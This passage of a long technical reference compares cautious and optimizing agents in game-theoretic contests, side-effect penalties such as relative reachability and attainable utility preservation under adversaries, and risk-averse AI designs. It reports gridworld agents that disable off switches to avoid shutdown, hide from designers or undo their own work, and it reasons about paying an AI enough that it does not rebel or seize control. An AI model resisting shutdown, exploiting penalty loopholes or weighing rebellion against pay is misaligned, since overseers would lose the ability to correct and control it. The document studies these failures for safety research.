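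It also matters whether the same two players keep meeting. Vega-Redondo and Palomino (1999) study a large population in which agents are paired anew every period and share an aspiration level based on a statistic such as the population's average payoff. Some cooperation survives if the agents respond strongly enough to payoffs below that level, but always among fewer than half of them.

### Copying whoever did better

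An agent could use its rival's last payoff as its aspiration instead of looking at its own past. The imitator in *Unbeatable imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) does this by copying the opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in that round, and otherwise repeating its own. In a 2010 working paper, Duersch and colleagues explain that the idea came from an experiment in which people played a market game against several learning programs. On average, people easily beat every program except the one that imitated.

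The theorem concerns symmetric two-player games, where both players have the same actions and the same payoffs. It assumes the imitator faces the toughest possible opponent, one that knows the imitator's rule and first move, never makes a mistake, has unlimited patience, and cares only about how far ahead it gets. Even this opponent can build an unlimited lead only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, where every action loses to another action in the cycle.

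The proof follows the opponent's lead from round to round:

1. The opponent never needs to play an action that puts it behind, because it could copy the imitator's current action and tie without changing what the imitator does next.
2. It can therefore add to its lead only by playing an action that beats the imitator's current one.
3. The imitator then copies that action, so the opponent needs another action that beats the new one.
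4. If the game has finitely many actions, the opponent can keep this up forever only by coming back to an action it has already used. That requires a cycle in which each action beats the one before.

An opponent can keep beating an imitator forever if the game has a cycle of moves in which each beats the one before, and the imitator starts inside it. Without such a cycle, the opponent runs out of winning moves. In rock-paper-scissors, an imitator that starts with rock loses to paper, copies paper, loses to scissors, copies scissors and loses to rock. After 100 rounds it has lost 100 times, while a player that chose at random would have broken even on average.

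A game with only two actions can't contain such a cycle. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting beats cooperating and nothing beats defecting, so the imitator can't fall more than 5 points behind, however long the game lasts. It plays this game exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration of 1. An optimizer that maximizes its own points, rather than its lead, will usually do best by cooperating with it.

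Duersch and colleagues prove that in many other games, including public goods games and simple models of arms races, the opponent's total lead can't exceed the largest possible gap from a single round. For some games, such as one in which two players bargain over a fixed sum, they prove only that the lead has some limit.

An imitator can do badly even when its opponent's lead is limited. Suppose two players can each put up to $10 a round into a shared fund, which pays each of them 70 cents for every dollar in it. If both put in $10, each makes a profit of $4. The fund pays them equally, so whoever puts in less comes out ahead by the difference. If the opponent drops straight to zero, it gains a lead of $10, and the imitator then puts in nothing either. If the opponent instead drops by $1 a round, it gains $1 in each of ten rounds, for the same total lead. In both cases the imitator falls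 no further behind, but both players now make nothing.

An imitator can even finish ahead of an optimizer that looks only one round ahead. Duersch and colleagues cite Schipper's 2009 result that imitators earn more than such optimizers in markets where firms choose how much to produce. For example, suppose two firms have no costs and sell at a price of $12 minus the total number of units. The imitator starts with 3 units, and the optimizer always makes the amount that would have earned it the most against the imitator's last output. The optimizer makes 4.5 units and earns more, so the imitator copies it. The optimizer then cuts back to 3.75 units, its best response to 4.5. The imitator now earns about $16.90 a round and the optimizer about $14.10, and neither changes its output again. An optimizer that planned further ahead could have matched the imitator's original 3 units, and both firms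 would have earned $18 a round.

The theorem depends on the imitator having the same options as its rival and seeing what the rival earned. Neither condition is guaranteed in business or war. A restrained agent might also be forbidden to copy the winning action.

### Which rules survive selection

A rule that does well in one game may do badly in another. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) compares several rules across thousands of random symmetric games with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 10. It then simulates evolution, in which rules that earn more become more common. One rule, maximin, picks the action with the best worst case. Another maximizes expected payoff, assuming the opponent is equally likely to choose either action. A third minimizes regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned with the best response to the opponent's action. The simulations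 also include altruistic and competitive agents, which care about the opponent's payoff as well as their own.

Maximin players and regret minimizers can choose different actions. Suppose the safe action yields 2 against a safe opponent and 3 against a bold one, while the bold action yields 1 against a safe opponent and 10 against a bold one. A maximin player picks the safe action because its worst payoff is 2, compared with 1 for the bold action. A regret minimizer picks the bold action because playing safe against a bold opponent forgoes 7, while playing bold against a safe opponent forgoes only 1. Two maximin players therefore get 2 each, and two regret minimizers get 10 each.

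In the simulated games, maximin agents averaged 6.46 against regret minimizers, and regret minimizers averaged 6.63 against each other. This difference is less than 3%, but selection still drove maximin out. Galeazzi and Franke prove that when all the agents judge actions by their worst case, only the type that thinks in terms of regret is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few newcomers of another type can't take over. Maximin does worse because it protects against opponents that want to do harm, and most opponents in random games aren't trying to.

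They also argue that regret minimization can outperform ordinary payoff maximization, but I find this much less convincing. When there are only two actions, minimizing the worst regret and maximizing the expected payoff against a 50/50 opponent always lead to the same choice, because both rules compare how much the first action gains in one case with how much it loses in the other. The tiny differences between their scores, such as 6.633 against 6.629, are therefore probably noise. With a small rate of mutation, about two thirds of the simulated population ended up judging actions by regret, but those agents acted just like the surviving payoff maximizers. The experiment gives evidence against always preparing for the worst, but doesn't show that maximizers lose.

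### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put a satisficer into an evolutionary tournament with language models. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The population of 24 agents started with two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. Every agent played every other agent in each of five phases. Strategies that scored above average per move could gain copies in the next phase, and those below average could lose them.

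The hand-written strategy Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1, so it is the satisficer with an aspiration of 2. The hand-written strategy closest to an optimizer is the Bayesian agent, which estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best response to the most likely one. The table gives the number of copies of each strategy in the last phase, when each started with two.

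| Language models | Chance of ending after each round | Satisficer | Bayesian agent | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 10% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Newer (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini) | 10% | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Newer | 75% | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The satisficer was the most successful strategy in one run and maintained its numbers in three others. It died out only when matches lasted little more than one round on average. Threats of later punishment can't work in such short matches, so the result depends almost entirely on the opening move. The only other survivor of that run, with eight copies, was a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting and then copies the opponent's last move. The Bayesian agent, which tried to outthink its opponent, also died out.

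In the short matches, Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and OpenAI's model in 95.7%. OpenAI's model kept cooperating where that was a losing move, but not because of any deliberate restraint, since Payne and Alloui-Cros had told both models to maximize their total score. In a sample of the models' written explanations from this run, Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in 146 of 148 cases, and OpenAI's model in 3 of 10. Their average scores per move over the whole run were still nearly equal, at 2.21 for Gemini and 2.17 for OpenAI's model, probably because OpenAI's model played only in the first two phases, when there were still cooperators to meet, while Gemini then spent most of its time among defectors.

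Cooperative models did better against more cooperative opponents. In a separate tournament, where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, three language models, the Bayesian agent and a random player each started with four copies. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku went back to cooperating 63% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 9% for Gemini. Claude still finished with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for OpenAI's model.

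Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so a difference of one or two copies may be luck. The models they tested are also old by now. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports striking parallels in the strategic styles of newer models from the same three companies, but in a different kind of game.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether cooperative agents can survive when opponents can read their strategies. Agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play on their behalf, and each program could read its opponent's code. After each ten-round game, the agents could study the result and rewrite their programs. Each pairing played ten such games, and this was repeated ten times. Some agents were told only to maximize their score, others to maximize it as cooperatively as possible while defending themselves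 against exploitation, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

The pure maximizers and the deceivers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate which types would spread through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. They also tried the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2. In this game, the pure maximizers took over from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation survived in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat takes only a few lines of code, whereas the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and timing that is harder to write into a program.

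## A side-effect penalty while an adversary changes the world

A designer who foresaw the harm pure maximizers do in the Coin Game could subtract the opponent's losses from a player's reward. Side-effect penalties address harm the designer did not foresee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that our surroundings are already fairly good by our standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. An agent that changes little beyond what its task requires should therefore do little harm.

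An attacker who is about to wreck the surroundings undermines this argument, because leaving them alone no longer preserves them and preventing the damage is itself a change. Whether the penalty then hinders a defender depends on what the designers compare the world with and which changes they count.

### Measuring change by what the agent can still do

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach. Write R(x, s) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller the longer the trip takes, and 0 if the trip is impossible. If c is the current state, b is the baseline state and there are N states, then:

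relative reachability penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

The sum runs over all states s. The max ignores states that have become easier to reach, so only losses count. Suppose a room has 100 possible states, and a vase is intact in 50 of them. A robot that breaks the vase can never reach those 50 again, so its penalty is 0.5 if we ignore travel times.

Earlier methods penalized an agent only for losing the ability to return to the starting state, so breaking one vase carried the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a gridworld, a simulated world made of a few squares, where a box blocked the agent's way. The shortest path pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer path pushed it to where the agent could still move it. Neither path let the agent restore the starting state exactly, because the agent ended up on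 the other side of the box. Agents with the older penalty took the shorter path, and agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer one.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with auxiliary goals, which are other goals the agent could have had. They named their method attainable utility preservation (AUP). Write Vᵢ(a) for the most the agent could still achieve on auxiliary goal i after taking action a:

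AUP penalty for a = Σ |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)|

agent's reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

λ sets the penalty's weight, and the scale keeps the penalty's size comparable across situations. Turner and colleagues hoped that an action that ruins many goals would usually ruin the correct one too, so that designers wouldn't need to know which goal was correct. In a version of the box test, five randomly generated goals were enough to produce careful behavior.

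AUP penalizes gains in what an agent can achieve as well as losses. Suppose an agent expects its designers to shut it down and hides in the factory. It can achieve more than it could have after a shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

λ is hard to choose. In these tests, agents with λ above 1 never finished a task that ended the episode, because ending it put every auxiliary goal out of reach. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the common practice of starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. They warn that the useful range may be narrow, and that a designer can miss it and go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

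### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld version of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach an unrelated goal square, which it can do just as fast without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the dish, the agent can't reach any state that has the dish in it. Agents with either relative reachability or the attainable-utility measure therefore took the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

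The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for allowing it. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, where the agent undoes its own good work. In another test, a vase was heading for the end of a belt, where it would break, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. Saving the vase made the world differ from the baseline for the rest of the episode. Under several versions of the penalty, agents collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt.

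Turner and colleagues designed the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. An AUP agent with this baseline and a model of the future passed all five of their gridworld tests. Each variant that changed the baseline, dropped the model or counted only losses failed at least one test.

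By 2021, Krakovna no longer favored the stepwise baseline. In an interview on the podcast AXRP that year, she described an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the baseline treats the open door as the default, along with any burglars who come in through it, so it penalizes the agent for closing the door. She wanted something closer to the original inaction baseline, with a better reward function to prevent the bad kind of offsetting, but she considered the choice of baseline an open question that might have no elegant answer.

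Lindner and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the difference between a task's consequences and the steps needed to complete it. An agent should leave the rescued vase alone because saving it was the point of the task, but it should close the door because opening it was only a means. None of the three baselines distinguishes between these cases.

### An attack in the next step

The analysis here is this reference's own. Suppose an agent runs a company's file server, and one of its auxiliary goals is to use the files. It can score 10 on that goal while the files are readable and 0 once an attacker has encrypted them. The attack will succeed in the next step unless the agent blocks it now. The table gives the penalty before multiplying by λ or dividing by the scale. Relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains.

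| Baseline | Losses only: block | Losses only: don't block | Any change: block | Any change: don't block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 10 at every step from then on | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 0 | 10, once | 0 |

With AUP's own combination, in the bottom row, saving the files incurs a penalty of 10. The agent will still block the attack if doing so increases its task reward by more than 10λ, whereas a full optimizer will block it for any gain.

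The agent would not be penalized for deleting the files itself, because the attacker was about to destroy them anyway. Krakovna and colleagues mention a similar problem with a self-driving car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in it.

The inaction baseline is even worse for a defender if the penalty counts any change, because the penalty continues for as long as the files survive. As in the example of the vase on the belt, if stopping the attack earns a single reward, the agent may do best to block the attacker, collect the reward and then let the attacker in.

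Only the starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason of its own to defend the files, because the agent receives a penalty of 10 if they are lost. But it receives the same penalty if an employee retires a database that nobody needs, so it tries to stop the employee too. An attacker could exploit this by making many harmless but irreversible changes to keep the defender busy during the real attack.

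No choice of formula can remove this trade-off. Krakovna's later work defines a penalty as free of interference if an agent with no task does best by following the baseline policy. If that policy is to do nothing, an agent with no task can't score higher by blocking an attack. A penalty that meets this condition can leave defense unpenalized, but the incentive to defend has to come from the task reward.

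The motive is therefore weakest for things the task reward doesn't cover. Suppose an attacker targets the backups first. A full optimizer protects them if it expects to need them later. An AUP agent may expect the same benefit, but it incurs an immediate penalty for protecting them.

### What the attacker can do with this

AUP's scale can make the worst attacks the most expensive to stop. Turner and colleagues give two options for it, and in their experiments they used the total that the agent could achieve on its auxiliary goals after doing nothing. That total shrinks during an attack, so the penalty grows. Suppose the agent has ten auxiliary goals worth 10 each, λ is 0.67 as in those experiments, and stopping an attack earns a task reward of 1:

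| Goals the attack would ruin | Penalty for blocking | Scale | What the agent pays | Does it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.07 | yes |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0.67 | yes |
| 9 | 90 | 10 | 6.03 | no |

The agent stops the small attacks and lets the largest one through. Designers could instead divide the side-effect penalty by the penalty for some mild action. The penalty for blocking would then grow only in proportion to the damage prevented.

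The penalty also depends on when the agent blocks the attack. Suppose the agent sees the attack coming two steps ahead and can block it in either step. If it does nothing now, it can still block in the next step, so the files are worth 10 to it whether it blocks now or waits. AUP's basic formula therefore doesn't penalize an early block, and an attacker gains by staying hidden until the last moment.

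An agent can use the same loophole to avoid being switched off, which weakens the case for building defenders that plan ahead. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, the designers would shut the agent down unless it disabled the off switch within the first two steps. Disabling it in the first step incurred almost no penalty, because the agent could still have disabled it in the second. Agents that used the basic formula disabled the switch.

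The fix is to compare longer futures. The agent imagines taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and compares that with doing nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues' agents left the switch alone when they used these inaction rollouts. But the same comparison removes the discount for early defense:

| When the agent blocks | Basic formula | With inaction rollouts |
|---|---|---|
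| In the last possible step | 10 | 10 |
| One step earlier | 0 | 10 |

Threats are also a problem, even if the penalty counts only losses. Suppose the attacker will encrypt the files if the agent keeps sending out the company's invoices. Working would lead to a loss of 10 and doing nothing would avoid it, so the agent gets a penalty of 10 for working under all three baselines. A full optimizer that can send invoices without the files would ignore the threat.

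Lindner and colleagues describe a version of this problem that arises without an opponent. In a chaotic environment, such as one affected by weather, even ordinary actions have large effects, so the agent either does nothing or needs a penalty so weak that it can do real damage. An opponent can create the same problem deliberately by tying large consequences to ordinary actions.

### Ways to let the agent defend itself

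Designers could penalize only losses. Blocking the adversary then incurs no penalty in the table, and the agent defends the files whenever its task gives it any reason to. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this by combining the stepwise baseline with a penalty for negative effects only.

Penalizing only losses removes the agent's willingness to let people switch it off. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses in reachability or attainable utility disabled the off switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. Turner and colleagues found the same when they changed AUP to count only losses. An attack and a shutdown can be identical in these formulas. For example, in both cases the agent might achieve 10 if it resists and 0 if it doesn't. Any penalty calculated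 from those numbers alone must treat resisting an attacker and resisting the designers alike. To distinguish the two cases, the agent needs to know who is acting and whether they have the right to.

Relative reachability may even penalize defense, because it treats every state as worth reaching. Suppose the server has 50 states with readable files and 50 in which the files are locked with the attacker's key. If the agent blocks the attack and doesn't have the key, it can no longer reach the 50 locked states. Compared with doing nothing, it has lost access to half of all states, so its penalty is 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people care about, which would fix this case but requires information about which states those are.

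Lindner and colleagues think this information is needed anyway. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of waste. The penalty may lead it to choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. On AXRP, Krakovna agreed that a useful measure of impact probably can't be neutral about values, but she still saw some advantage in writing the penalty as a separate term, because people could inspect it more easily.

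Another approach is to build the defense into the baseline. If the agent compares the world with one in which a competent guard was on duty, it gets no penalty for blocking the attack and a penalty of 10 for failing to block it. Lindner and colleagues say that the baseline should be a safe policy, and that doing nothing is often unsafe, such as when an AI is driving on a highway. Experts could write a better default for each job, but this takes time and isn't always possible. Against an adversary, they would also have to decide in advance what the guard protects. The attacker can target anything they leave out, but if they include everything, the guard will stop employees from retiring old databases.

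*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that compares an agent with one that always delegates to a human. A side-effect penalty could use the same baseline, so that it would not penalize the agent for blocking an attack that a human in its place would have blocked. This seems sensible for slow attacks, but a human can't respond in time to an attack that takes less than a second, so the baseline is inaction again.

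Designers could also exempt the task's consequences from the penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest doing this with a causal graph, a map of what causes what. The penalty would not apply to states that follow from completing the task, but it would still apply to other changes. If the task is to stop a particular attack, readable files are a consequence of success, so the agent can keep them without a penalty.

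They worked this out only for tasks with a definite goal state and left other tasks as an open problem. Guarding a server earns reward over time and has no such state. The graph would also have to include the attacker, who has a strong reason to hide. A broader task also broadens the exemption. If the task is to make sure that nobody can attack the server, disabling other people's computers becomes part of the goal.

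A simpler version rewards the agent for every step in which the task's result still stands, such as every hour the files are readable. Krakovna has proposed this as a way to prevent bad offsetting. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty may also outweigh real harm. An agent that is still rewarded after the task is done also has a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

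*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes the opposite approach, giving an agent five objectives in strict order of priority, with a form of AUP ranked above the task reward. If that objective penalizes a last-moment block as the original AUP does, no task reward can outweigh the penalty. This order makes sense if the designers fear their own agent more than attackers.

### Newer penalties and other people

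*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score each possible action, and the system penalizes the agent based on how far those scores differ from those of a cautious default. The system raises the penalty's weight, λ, after a harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones. In a modified software-repair test, weak overseers kept the rate of harm by a stronger agent with hostile aims close to a chosen level.

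The guarantee holds even in adversarial settings, as long as enough caution eventually prevents harm. An outside attacker can violate that condition by making inaction harmful. If the designers counted every successful attack as a harmful outcome, each one would raise λ and make the agent less likely to block the next.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a simulated user in a small grid shared with a bystander. They measured the bystander's control, meaning how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next, and compared it with a grid in which the assistant moved at random. Depending on its powers and objective, the assistant reduced the bystander's control in 27% to 96% of the random layouts. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96%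 when the assistant inferred the user's goal and pursued it, and 27% when it tried to give the user as much control as possible.

Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and AUP can miss this kind of harm, because a state can remain reachable even when the bystander no longer has any say in whether it comes about. A defender that stopped an attack by freezing every employee's account might therefore incur only a very small penalty for the freeze. So an AUP agent could be slow to defend itself and still harm bystanders when it did.

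They also tried rewarding the assistant for how much control both people had. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's control in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. In a contest, an objective like this would need to leave out the attacker, or the agent would try to preserve the attacker's control too.

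Dividing blame among agents doesn't solve that problem either. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers robots that are harmless alone but do damage together. Its method divides a joint penalty among the robots based on what would have happened if each had acted differently. This works when one designer controls all the robots, but an attacker won't accept a share of the penalty.

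The same is true of a rival company that leaves the penalty out. Turner has written that he sees no good account yet of how to overcome the game-theoretic problem of getting everyone to deploy low-impact systems. He was excited about the research mainly because it kept clarifying what impact and power-seeking are. The incentives look bad because side effects fall largely on other people, while the company that uses the penalty has a slower defense. Companies deciding whether to keep their penalties may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma.

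## Risk-averse bettors, and AI systems trained to be risk-averse

A risk-averse agent holds back only from gambles, whereas an agent with a side-effect penalty may hold back even when it is certain of the result. Risk aversion can be an advantage in a long contest, because an agent that keeps accepting gambles with a good average outcome may eventually lose everything.

### Two bettors and a biased coin

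Suppose two bettors start with $100 each and bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The bets are at even money, so a $10 stake wins or loses $10. One bettor maximizes expected wealth. Every dollar it puts on heads earns 20 cents on average, so it bets everything it has in every round.

The other bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, which makes halving its money as bad as doubling it is good. This is the Kelly rule, after the engineer John Kelly, who published it in 1956. If a bettor stakes a fraction f of its wealth, the logarithm grows each round by an average of:

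0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.2, so the Kelly bettor always stakes 20% of what it has.

After ten rounds, the all-in bettor has $619 on average and the Kelly bettor has $148. But the all-in bettor's average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance that it wins ten times in a row and holds $102,400. The other 99.4% of the time it is broke. The Kelly bettor typically wins six rounds and loses four, which leaves it with $122. It has about a 37% chance of finishing below $100, but it never goes broke.

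The gap between average and typical results widens with time:

| Share of wealth staked each round | Average after 100 rounds | Median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | about $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | about $8.3 billion | $0 |

A bettor who stakes 40% typically loses money, even though every single bet is in its favor.

Leo Breiman proved a general version in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961). If independent, favorable bets continue forever, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to that of any bettor with an essentially different strategy grows without limit, with probability one. "Essentially different" excludes strategies that depart from the Kelly rule only briefly or by ever smaller amounts. Breiman also showed that, for very large targets, no strategy reaches the target noticeably faster on average.

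Whether the cautious Kelly bettor loses therefore depends on whether the standard is average wealth or how often it finishes ahead. After ten rounds, an expected-wealth maximizer in the same position would have averaged four times the Kelly bettor's wealth, but the Kelly bettor finishes ahead 99.4% of the time.

### Finishing ahead of one rival

Breiman's theorem is about the very long run. In a contest with a fixed end, a rival that cares only about finishing ahead can nearly always beat the Kelly bettor by a tiny amount.

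Suppose the rival copies each of the Kelly bettor's bets but adds one cent to the first. If that bet wins, the rival is a cent ahead and copies exactly from then on. If it loses, the rival adds two cents to the next bet, then four, and keeps doubling until a bet wins. Over ten rounds, the rival finishes one cent ahead unless it loses all ten bets, which happens about once in 9,500 games and leaves it $10.23 behind.

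Bell and Cover (1980), in *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment*, use a fair randomization to defeat this trick. Before betting, the Kelly bettor swaps its $100 for a random amount between $0 and $200, with every amount equally likely. The average is still $100, but a lead of one cent now hardly ever decides the contest. They prove that no rival can then finish ahead with probability above one half, even if the rival also randomizes its starting wealth fairly.

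The proof relies on a property of the Kelly rule. Let W be the rival's final wealth per dollar it started with, and W* the Kelly bettor's. The average of W/W* is never above 1. For a rival that stakes a fraction f in one round of the coin game, for example, it is:

0.6 × (1 + f)/1.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f)/0.8 = 1

Let U be the Kelly bettor's random starting amount, in units of $100. The rival finishes ahead only if U is less than W/W*. Because U is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance of this for any given value of W/W* is at most half that value. W/W* averages at most 1, so the rival's overall chance of finishing ahead is at most one half.

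The rival must not see the random draw before it bets. To an agent that really values money logarithmically, the draw is as bad as losing 26% of its wealth, or about 15 rounds of typical growth, a loss that the average doesn't reflect. Such an agent would accept the draw only if it also cared about finishing first.

### Many rivals and one prize

The Kelly bettor's advantage can disappear when it faces many rivals. Suppose 1,000 rivals each bet everything they have on their own coin in each of ten rounds. Each has a 99.4% chance of going broke, but the chance that at least one survives is about 99.8%. A survivor has 1,024 times its starting stake, while the Kelly bettor can have at most 6.2 times its own, so the Kelly bettor almost never comes first even though it beats almost every individual rival.

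This result holds only if the rivals bet independently and the contest is short. If they all bet on the same coin, they all go broke 99.4% of the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that any of the 1,000 rivals is still solvent is under 4%, so the Kelly bettor usually comes first again. The number of rivals would have to grow by two thirds every round to keep the chance of a survivor constant.

In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) ask whether selection in winner-take-all contests produces risk-takers. In their model, individuals inherit their attitude to risk, choose among gambles and compete in groups, and only the individual with the best result in each group reproduces. In large groups, selection favors gambles with a high chance of an extremely good result, even if their average result is worse.

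Suppose cautious types take a sure payoff of 2, while bold types take a 10% chance of 10 and otherwise get nothing. The bold gamble averages only 1. The table shows how often a lone member of each type wins its group.

| Group size | An equal share of wins | One bold type among cautious ones | One cautious type among bold ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 66% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.003% |

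In groups of 5, selection removes the bold types. In groups of 20, each type wins more than its share when rare, so both survive. In groups of 100, the cautious types die out, even though they earn twice as much on average as the bold types.

The rule that second place is worth nothing is what hurts risk-averse agents. A patent race comes close to having this rule, but a restaurant can do well without being the most profitable in its city. A player who is behind near the end of a game has good reason to gamble, whatever its attitude to risk.

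### Spending to win

In many contests, players spend money or effort to improve their chance of winning. Risk aversion gives a player a reason to spend less, because a loser doesn't get back what it spent, but also a reason to spend more, because spending makes losing less likely. *Risk Aversion in Contests* (Skaperdas and Gan, 1995) shows that the more cautious player tends to be at a disadvantage when its effort leaves it worse off by the same amount whether it wins or loses, and at an advantage when its liability is limited, so that a loser is no worse off for having spent more.

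Suppose a cautious player values a wealth of w dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01w), and its rival maximizes expected wealth. Each player's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, and neither gets its money back. If each makes its best response to the other, the results are:

| Prize | Cautious player spends | Rival spends | Cautious player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $22.50 | $24.90 | 47% |
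| $1,000 | $10 | $90 | 10% |
| $1 million | 1 cent | $99.99 | 0.01% |

The cautious player gets almost no extra utility from winning more than a few hundred dollars, but it still loses utility by spending. It therefore gives up almost at once when the prize is large, and its rival wins a million-dollar prize for about $100.

Now suppose each player has $100 to divide between fighting and saving. The winner takes everything that both players saved, and the loser ends up with nothing. The same cautious player spends about $62 on fighting, its rival spends $49, and the cautious player wins 56% of the time. It fights harder because it cares more about ending up with something than about how much it wins.

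### An AI that wants only a little more

The cautious player's utility function is the one that *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends as a target for training:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, utility is 0 at zero wealth, 0.63 at $100 and 0.98 at $400, and never quite reaches 1. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the agent's attitude to a given gamble stays the same however rich it gets.

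The formula shows how little such an AI would accept in return for cooperating. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it unlimited wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It also thinks that if it cooperates, there is only a 51% chance that people will pay what they promised. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, so an offer of x dollars is enough if:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

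This holds once x is just above $393, so $394 is enough. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future pay by 10% a year.

The necessary payment depends mainly on the gap between the two probabilities:

| Chance of payment | Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | about $81 |
| 51% | 50% | about $394 |
| 99.9% | 99% | about $471 |
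| 90% | 95% | no amount is enough |

A wide range of α values would work. With α = 0.000001, the AI is nearly risk-neutral for gambles worth about $1,000, but a payment of about $3.94 million still prevents the rebellion. If the AI is too risk-averse, however, it might steal $10 that it is nearly certain to get instead of working for a less certain $394.

A Kelly bettor would be much harder to pay off, because logarithmic utility has no upper limit. Suppose failure or an unpaid promise would leave the AI with $1, while a successful rebellion would bring it a quadrillion dollars. If rebellion still has a 50% chance of success and the promise a 51% chance of being kept, an AI with logarithmic utility would have to be offered more than $500 trillion to cooperate.

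The CARA agent's wealth grows more slowly than a Kelly bettor's. On the 60% coin it stakes about $20 a round, whether it has $1,000 or $1 million. Starting with $1,000, it has about $3,000 after 500 rounds, while a Kelly bettor with the same start typically has over $23 million. Thornley and MacAskill count this slow growth as an advantage. They intend their AI to lose a contest to accumulate resources, since an AI that is reluctant to invest can hardly grow rich enough to take control gradually.

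Running many copies of an AI doesn't change this, even if the copies could share the results of their gambles. A CARA agent that would turn down each of several independent gambles would also turn down the whole set. This is true even though sharing results reduces risk, as it does for the owner of the 1,000 all-in bettors, who takes much less risk than any one of them.

### Whether it can do risky work

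Critics object that useful work often requires risk. An AI that runs a large company has to invest, and one that tries to coordinate a slowdown in AI development may need to acquire resources and then risk them. An AI that cares about little beyond its next few hundred dollars seems badly suited to either job.

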